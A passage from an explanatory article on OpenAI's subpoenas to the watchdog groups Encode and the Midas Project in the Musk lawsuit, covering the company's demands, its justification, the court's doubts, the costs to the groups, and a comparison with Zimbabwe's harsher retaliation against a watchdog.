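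OpenAI asked whether Musk had funded or worked with the groups. It also asked the Midas Project to name every donor, with dates and amounts, and to hand over all its documents about OpenAI's governance. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. OpenAI demanded all of Encode's documents about SB 53, a bill that California's lawmakers were still considering.

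Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas in posts reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. He said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He said subpoenas were a routine step in litigation and did not accuse Encode of anything. He wrote that the request about SB 53 used standard wording, which lawyers would expect to narrow in negotiation. He also said that several groups, including the Midas Project, had run campaigns in support of Musk's position, and that some had only recently been formed.

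OpenAI had a fair reason to ask Encode about Musk, since Encode had chosen to take part in his case. Its reason for seeking Encode's documents on SB 53, or the Midas Project's conversations about OpenAI's governance, is much less clear. The Midas Project had not joined the case. Johnston wrote that it had existed for 19 months, had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and had called OpenAI "saintly in comparison" with xAI, as Futurism reported. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

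The court also had doubts. In August a judge who had let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's attempt to buy the company said they were reconsidering that decision, "having seen the scope" of its requests. Encode refused to hand over its private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied to its objection. Johnston also did not hand over everything OpenAI had asked for. Kwon wrote in October that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered when the period for gathering evidence closed. Musk's case went to trial in April 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

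The subpoenas still did some damage. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life, and kept quiet about the full demands until the governor had signed SB 53, to avoid distracting from the bill. A watchdog that accuses large companies of breaking the law needs legal insurance, but when the Midas Project tried to buy it after the subpoenas, every insurer refused, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

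Neither group stopped criticising OpenAI. In 2026, The Midas Project twice accused it of breaking SB 53, and Calvin publicly supported the first accusation. OpenAI's own staff also criticised it. Joshua Achiam, who led its work on keeping to its mission, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

OpenAI's conduct was far less severe than Zimbabwe's. Zimbabwean officials raided a man's home, beat one of his relatives and jailed the man himself for about five weeks on a criminal charge. OpenAI sent civil demands that the recipients could contest before a judge, and largely did. It did not have anyone detained, hurt or charged with a crime. Its critics faced legal costs, stress and the loss of insurance, but they could complain in the national press without fear of arrest.

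But both cases threatened the people who supply watchdogs with information. Zimbabwe's agents took the centre's documents, and OpenAI asked for records that included the Midas Project's confidential conversations with former employees. Even an unsuccessful demand could discourage the next employee from speaking. Watchdogs can't count the people who decide not to contact them, so this may be the hardest effect of retaliation to measure.
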